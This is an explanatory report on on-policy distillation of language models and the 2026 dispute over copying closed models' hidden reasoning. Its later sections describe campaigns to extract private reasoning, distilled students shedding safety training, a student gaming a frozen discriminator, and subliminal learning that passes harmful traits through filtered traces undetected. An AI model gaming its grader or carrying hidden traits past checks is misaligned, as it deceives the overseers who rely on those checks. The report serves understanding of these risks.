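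| Route from 60% | AIME 2024 | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| more fine-tuning, to 2 million examples | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| on-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10^19 | 8.2 × 10^19 |

On-policy distillation takes about a ninth of the compute that longer fine-tuning would if the teacher's traces already exist, and about a thirtieth if someone has to generate them. Thinking Machines Lab did not run the longer fine-tuning, but estimated its result from the trend up to 400,000 examples. It also estimates that Qwen's reinforcement learning run, which reached 68%, took about as much compute as the longer fine-tuning would have. Both routes in the table also need the first 400,000 examples, and with those included, on-policy distillation takes roughly a quarter to a third of the compute.

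A second experiment compared the speed of the two methods more directly. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps. The lab estimates that distillation needed 50 to 100 times less compute, partly because it also works with shorter answers and smaller batches. It argues that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, which a student can learn quickly once a teacher has done that search.

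The same copying worked when the student trained on a single calculus problem about a limit. The student made 5,120 attempts at it, the teacher graded each one, and the student came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. One limit problem can teach little of the number theory and geometry in that exam, so the student presumably learned a way of working that let it use mathematics it already knew. This fits the view that this kind of training mostly draws out existing ability.

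### Several specialists, one student

Improving a model at one skill often makes it worse at another, which the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls the "see-saw" effect. Xiaomi, which develops MiMo-V2-Flash, therefore trained a separate specialist for each skill and combined them into one student through on-policy distillation. The specialist in each question's subject graded the student's answer.

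Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, tested the approach on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They first fine-tuned the base model on a broad set of examples. From that model they trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. The student started from the same fine-tuned model. To average results across subjects, they measured how much of the specialist's gain each method kept:

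$$\frac{\text{combined model's score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{specialist's score} - \text{starting score}}.$$

On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the starting model scored 35.8%, the specialist 51.2% and the distilled student 50.4%, so the student kept 14.6 points of the specialist's 15.4-point gain, or 95%. The last column of the table also includes two instruction-following tests.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Gain kept |
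|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 45.4% | 54.5% | 35.8% | 0% |
| specialist in each subject | 54.8% | 63.7% | 51.2% | 100% |
| on-policy distillation | 51.5% | 65.3% | 50.4% | 94% |
| reinforcement learning on all subjects at once | 52.7% | 63.8% | 48.8% | 88% |
| adding up the specialists' weight changes | 49.4% | 64.0% | 48.8% | 86% |
| fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 51.6% | 63.4% | 45.8% | 82% |
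| reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 48.5% | 61.9% | 47.8% | 78% |
| averaging the specialists' weights | 47.8% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 33% |

On-policy distillation came first overall, but in mathematics it tied with joint reinforcement learning, which trains on all subjects at once. Much of its lead over that method comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the 1.6-point difference is eight problems out of 500. The student needed roughly 25,000 to 30,000 attempts each for instructions and software, compared with at least 150,000 for joint reinforcement learning. But each specialist had already used 150,000 or more, so the whole process didn't take fewer attempts. Its practical advantage is that teams can train the specialists in parallel and, if one run fails, restart only that specialist.

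Ma and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the mathematics specialist with a stronger teacher, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. The student scored 45.6% on AIME 2025 and 51.6% on AIME 2026, no better overall than before distillation. With a second version of the loss, which compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and both scores fell below 1%. At the start of training, the larger model's probabilities differed from the student's about five times as much as the specialist's had.

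Qwen's developers had used the same large model as a teacher without trouble, but their students had first trained on text from Qwen3 teachers. Ma and colleagues' student had instead learned mathematics from an existing collection of traces. A student probably needs to write somewhat like its teacher before the teacher's grades are useful.

Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model improved from 89.3% to 94.1% on AIME 2025, just above its teacher's 93.9%. Other developers now use similar methods.

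- DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers, whose probabilities for every token in the vocabulary it was trained to match, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).
- The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. They do not fit on the processors together, so the system loads whichever one a question needs.
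- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging one expert in reasoning and multi-step tasks with another in helpfulness and safety.
- *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models that use several teachers.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that these teachers are usually the same size as the student. Developers thus now use the method to combine their own models as well as to shrink large ones.

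Simpler methods may do nearly as well. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned training on the teachers' text matched multi-teacher distillation, and merging weights recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) adds that rejection-sampling fine-tuning with several teachers, which trains the student on the specialists' correct answers, can be enough when the specialists remain close to the student. On-policy distillation can also fail to pass on some specialists' skills, and *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that the result depends strongly on the student's starting model.

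### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is another version of the student, such as an earlier one that still has a skill the student has lost. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned about the company. GLM-5's developers also finish training by distilling from an earlier version, to restore skills lost between stages of reinforcement learning.

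The teacher can also be the current model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The student sees only the question and learns to write as if it had the solution. The evidence for this method is poor, though it would be very useful in mathematics because it needs no stronger model. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* finds that the gains from two such methods do not consistently carry over to new problems in mathematics, science, programming and tool use. The updates also pointed in a rather different direction from those that would raise the expected score. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Olmo 3 7B Think got worse under every condition tested, whichever answers the teacher received.

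The extra information may not need to be correct. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher reasoning traces from a larger model and found that it mostly made little difference whether the traces ended in the correct answer. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on the incorrect traces produced much weaker students. The researchers suggest that the student benefits from the larger model's style of reasoning even when the result is wrong. Alternatively, correctness may not matter because the teacher makes little use of the solution.

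### When the teacher is closed

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Anyone can calculate these with an open model. Closed services generally don't provide them, though they may report probabilities for the tokens their own models generate, which was enough for Yan and colleagues' selection method.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, by a team at Microsoft, offers a substitute that uses only text. The team trains a second model, called a discriminator, to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. It starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives each response a score, $D$. For a teacher response $y_T$ and a student response $y_S$ to the same prompt, its loss is

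$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the teacher's response scores 2 points higher, it falls to 0.13. The student trains with GRPO, using its own score from the discriminator as the reward. As the student's responses become more like the teacher's, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

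The discriminator has to keep learning. When the team froze it, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. Both models also need preparation, in which the student trains on the teacher's text while the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. When the discriminator skipped this step, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

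The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o then graded the students on 500 others.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | With the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The test barely separates a frontier model from a much smaller one, since the largest student was within two points of GPT-5-Chat's 51.7 before any training. That student appears to have caught up with GPT-5-Chat after training, but the gains over fine-tuning are more convincing because they appear for every student and on three other sets of prompts. Human raters also preferred the new method's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison.

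*Distillation without the dark* (February 2026), by Baseten, a company that sells computing for AI models, describes a smaller replication. Baseten trained Qwen3-4B on about 20,000 answers from GPT-5.2. The student improved on the version that had only completed the preparation stage but remained behind its teacher.

All of these tests measure the quality of chat answers, and none is a mathematics benchmark. Gudibande and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a student can sound like ChatGPT without gaining its abilities, and a discriminator rewards this kind of resemblance. However, the Microsoft students shared fewer short phrases with the teacher than the fine-tuned students did, so they were not simply copying its wording more closely. It is not yet known whether they also reason better.

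Other substitutes use written scores from the closed teacher, as *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead uses the teacher's answers to draw up a marking scheme for each question. Like the discriminator, these methods grade whole responses, so they lose the token-by-token grading that makes on-policy distillation fast. In mathematics, an answer key already grades the whole solution with almost no effort, but a closed teacher can add the reasoning that leads to the answer, if its developer lets users see it.

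## Hidden reasoning and the dispute over copying closed models, 2024 to 2026

Developers of the strongest closed models mostly keep the models' reasoning private. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of it since o1 in 2024. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, note that Google and Anthropic also limit what users see, such as by hiding the full trace or replacing it with a shorter summary. A competitor can therefore buy any number of answers, but not the full reasoning behind them.

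Closed developers also restrict what customers may do with the answers. OpenAI's revised usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), they bar anyone building a substitute for OpenAI's models from using those models or their output to write training data or tasks, to grade or rank answers, or to select data. The rules also apply to people who do this work for someone else.

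That covers nearly every use of closed models as teachers since 2022, including writing questions for MetaMath and Xwin-Math. Academic projects like these may fall outside the ban, which depends on the purpose of the work.

OpenAI objects to what it calls adversarial distillation, which means using another company's output without permission to build a model of similar ability and then releasing that model without comparable safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the term only for copying that serves a foreign adversary. Copying by an American start-up that broke OpenAI's terms could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's.

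The protections inconvenience ordinary customers too. With GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, programs that shorten or edit earlier parts of a conversation can cost more to run and give worse answers, because the model has to redo its reasoning. Anthropic, which introduced its own measures in October, says it wrongly blocks under 0.1% of requests, but it charges for blocked requests.

Closed developers justify these measures by arguing that full traces teach a student model more than summaries do, that leading open models get much of their ability from closed ones, and that copying passes on abilities without safeguards.

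### Full traces and summaries

OpenAI tested the value of full traces itself and described the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. The teacher, an Astra-class model, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries that users can see and another on the full traces, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning.

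The table shows their scores on two cybersecurity tests, as reported by 日本時事新聞. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browsers and other software. The budget limits the number of weighted tokens the student can generate.

| Test | Budget | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | about 520,000 | before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
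| ExploitBench | about 520,000 | after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | about 16,000 | after | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the largest budget, the student trained on full traces scored 8 to 10 points higher. With a small budget it scored lower, probably because it had learned to reason at length and used up the budget before finishing. Students trained on long mathematical traces also do worse when a limit cuts off their reasoning.

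Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries could do almost nothing on SEC-bench Pro. Afterwards, it reached four fifths of the other student's score. On ExploitBench, the gap between the two students widened. OpenAI concluded that protecting full traces limits how much ability a copier gains, and plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the experiment did not include mathematics.

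*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how long the advantage lasts. It reports that, after further reinforcement learning, training on material that closed services already show their users improved reasoning as much as training on full hidden traces did.

Researchers can run a cleaner comparison with open teachers because their full traces are available to everyone. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and gpt-oss-120B. Two other models shortened every trace, with instructions to keep the essential steps and the answer. The table shows students' average accuracy after fine-tuning on the Qwen teacher's traces with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The percentages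 in the headings are the average length of the compressed traces relative to the originals.

| Student | Full traces | Compressed to 14% | Compressed to 9% | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

Full traces gave the highest accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. Compressed traces gave 89% to 96% of that accuracy, made training 2 to 7.6 times as fast, and led to much shorter answers. Training on answers alone did worst, and it failed with full fine-tuning, where two of the three students kept generating text until they hit the length limit on 99.9% of the questions.

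Griot and colleagues also tried truncating the full traces to the length of the compressed versions. Truncation usually did no better than compression and was clearly worse for some of the smaller students, so the compressed rewrites evidently kept useful steps.

These results probably overstate slightly how useful summaries are. The models that compressed the traces were meant to keep what a solver needs, while a company writes its summaries for readers and may leave out more. More than 60% of the training questions were medical, and the mathematics was at school level. Long traces may matter more on competition problems, where a solver has to try several approaches.

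Allouah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on output from three closed commercial models and compared this with training on questions and final answers alone. They call this output "traces" in their appendix, but explain elsewhere that it consisted of the summaries those services show to users. The last row of the table comes from their main experiment, in which they trained the same model on the reasoning of an open teacher model.

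| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, summaries | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, summaries | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, summaries | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, unsummarised traces | about 57% | 15.2% |

On GSM8K, training on the summaries raised the score by about 50 points over training on answers alone. Allouah and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume summaries prevent distillation. But most of the 50-point gain probably comes from training on written steps of any kind, which need not come from a frontier model. Raghavendra and colleagues had brought Llama 3 8B to 46.5% with 1,000 solutions written by people. The near-zero scores before training are also misleading. A model of this size can solve some grade-school problems, so it was probably failing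 to give its answers in the expected form.

On MATH, the summaries added only 1 to 5 points over answers alone. The open teacher's traces did about as well as the summaries from Claude and GPT, so the summary format probably wasn't what mainly limited the gains. A student with 3 billion parameters may learn little from long solutions to hard problems. The comparison is rough, however, because the teachers differ and the open teacher's traces stopped at 1,024 tokens, which is short for MATH.

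A developer can rewrite reasoning traces to make them nearly useless for training, but this may also make them useless to readers. Allouah and colleagues examined a published method of this kind. Its developers reported that a Llama 3.2 3B student's GSM8K score fell from 57.7% to 8.6%. The rewriting had cut the median trace in the training set from 240 words to 2.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic reported in 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told the US Congress in February that DeepSeek was trying to distil American models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in early July and aimed to obtain the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI attributed the core of the operation to people connected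 with Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. Google has described similar activity without naming anyone.

These attributions rest on the accusers' own investigations. DeepSeek answered an earlier form of the charge in 2025, in the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature*. It acknowledged that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers by OpenAI models, but said it had not deliberately added any. That statement predates the 2026 accusations and does not cover DeepSeek's later models.

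CNAS treats the accusations as established and argues that the copying must have been worthwhile. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens. It calculates that each of the three companies' shares would still far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, a figure from the research group Epoch AI. The report describes the difference as "orders of magnitude", but an equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 figure.

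The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a model benefits from them. Muennighoff and colleagues got almost the same AIME score by training on 1,000 selected traces as on all 59,000. No one outside the three companies knows how many of the exchanges ended up in a training set.

The think tank's other evidence is indirect. It cites Chinese researchers' remarks about relying on shortcuts, and Epoch AI measurements in which distillation raised a model's scores on particular benchmarks. It also argues that companies in such a competitive market would probably not have spent so much on something that did not work.

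Measuring the effect of copying directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied text. CNAS concedes that outsiders lack the accused companies' starting models and both sets of data, and that such training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which may be because scientific skills are easier to copy or because Chinese developers chose to work on them.

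### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Olmo models, thinks the benefit of training on closed models' text is limited and shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), he argues that such text helps mainly in early fine-tuning, where it introduces a way of reasoning that later stages build on. A typical training set has around a million prompts. He thinks this training also explains why some Chinese models call themselves Claude, since a model that learns to predict Claude's text picks up its phrases.

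After this first stage, a developer still has to generate and filter more data, use something like rejection sampling, and run a lot of reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest closed models to grade answers during reinforcement learning, because it would be expensive and the grades are unreliable. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came too late to influence Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

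The history of mathematical training mostly supports Lambert. In 2023 the best open models depended heavily on text from GPT models. By early 2025, DeepSeek had greatly improved its base model's mathematics with reinforcement learning alone. Developers who combine several specialist models use their own models as teachers, since closed services generally withhold the token probabilities these developers need. Lambert also reports that open projects have had trouble using the strongest teachers, as OpenThoughts did with R1.

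One weakness in Lambert's argument is that a small contribution at the start can matter for everything that follows, because reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model already sometimes finds. CNAS similarly argues that better fine-tuning lets a model solve more problems during reinforcement learning and so learn from harder ones. Lambert himself expects copied text to be most useful when a model enters a new field, and cites CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. In mathematics, open teacher models were strong enough by 2026 to provide that initial help.

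Neither side's evidence shows how much any particular model gained. The accusations, if true, show that developers wanted closed models' reasoning. Lambert explains why the gain could be modest, but he gives no measurements, and he has a stake in the answer because he develops open models.

### Distillation with permission

Closed developers accept some forms of distillation. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* counts distillation as authorised when it takes place within one company or when an open model's licence permits it. The results include cheaper models, models for special tasks and models that run on a phone or laptop. OpenAI also sells tools that let business customers distil its models for their own use.

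American developers of open models rely on this freedom. CNAS gives the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 as an example of legitimate distillation. The OpenThoughts project used the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as teachers, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows this. Distillation also happens in the other direction, as when researchers at China's Alibaba Cloud used one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models as the teacher for DASD-4B-Thinking.

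General rules against distillation would hurt these projects as well as the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic complain about. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every method it associates with unauthorised copying also has harmless uses, which makes harmless use hard to tell apart from copying. By forbidding rivals to learn from their closed models, American companies' current terms of use may also unintentionally give American open developers a stronger reason to learn from Chinese models instead.

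Lambert suspects that open models may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them and experiment freely. If so, closed developers' restrictions would hinder open projects less than they seem to. There would also be less reason to suspect that Chinese open models mainly pass on what their developers copied from Claude and GPT.

### Abilities without safeguards

Closed developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum's brief states that a distilled model can keep its teacher's programming ability while learning little or none of its safety training. The brief offers no test results, but the claim is plausible because a training set of worked solutions contains few refusals, and a filter for correct answers would remove those.

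OpenAI's experiment addresses the part of the claim about ability. The teacher had worked on programming and defensive tasks, but the students' skills extended to a test of exploiting weaknesses. The published scores don't measure whether the students would refuse such tasks.

DeepSeek's distilled student models provide some evidence on the other half. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 assessment by Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues, found that a model distilled from R1 did worse on safety tests than the safety-trained model it had started from. Training on R1's text had apparently weakened the student's existing safeguards. But R1 was less safe than OpenAI's closed o3-mini in the same assessment, so the result does not show what happens when the teacher has strong safeguards.

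In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested whether unwanted behaviour, in this case censorship, passes from one model to another along with a skill. They trained OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens politically sensitive subjects. They work at CTGT, an American company that offers AI models to the financial industry.

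They wrote 152 pairs of similar questions, with only one question in each pair sensitive in China. One pair asks about the Great Leap Forward famine and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. DeepSeek's model attributed the Chinese famine to bad weather and poor management and declined to give a death toll. For the Soviet famine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million.

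Four language models from different American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The table shows the average scores for the 76 pairs on political subjects. The gap is the average difference within pairs, excluding a few pairs without valid scores.

| Model | Sensitive questions | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
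| gpt-oss-120b trained on its own corrected text | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b trained on DeepSeek's text | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The student showed no sign of its teacher's censorship, but it may not have learned much from the teacher. A copy of the student trained on its own corrected reasoning did equally well on the finance test, so training on DeepSeek's text gave no advantage there. A student that relied more on its teacher, or that trained on questions about history and politics, might inherit more of the censorship.

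This is reassuring for a bank that wants to use a Chinese teacher. It also gives some support to the closed developers, because if a student can learn financial reasoning without picking up its teacher's censorship, it can probably learn mathematics without picking up its teacher's refusals of dangerous requests. The student keeps any safeguards from its own starting model that survive the new training. Its developer can also add safety training afterwards, as any other developer would have to.

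A teacher model can still pass traits to a student through unrelated text when both share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

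The effect also appeared with mathematical reasoning. Cloud and colleagues took a teacher that had learned to give harmful answers and had it write reasoning traces for GSM8K questions. They kept only traces with correct answers and no visible sign of harmful intent. Students trained on these traces gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than students of a normal teacher did. Filtering by answer, the main quality check in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, did not prevent this.

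A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why the shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any given text, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

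$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The student therefore never moves against the direction in which the teacher changed, whatever the text is about. Two models with different base models have no such correspondence between their weights, and in the experiments the traits did not pass between them.

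An open student trained on outputs from Claude or GPT has a different base model from its teacher, so it should not acquire its teacher's hidden traits, good or bad, in this way. The risk is greater when a developer distils several specialists into one student, because the specialists and the student usually start from the same model. A fault that one specialist developed during reinforcement learning could then pass to the student through ordinary mathematics problems.
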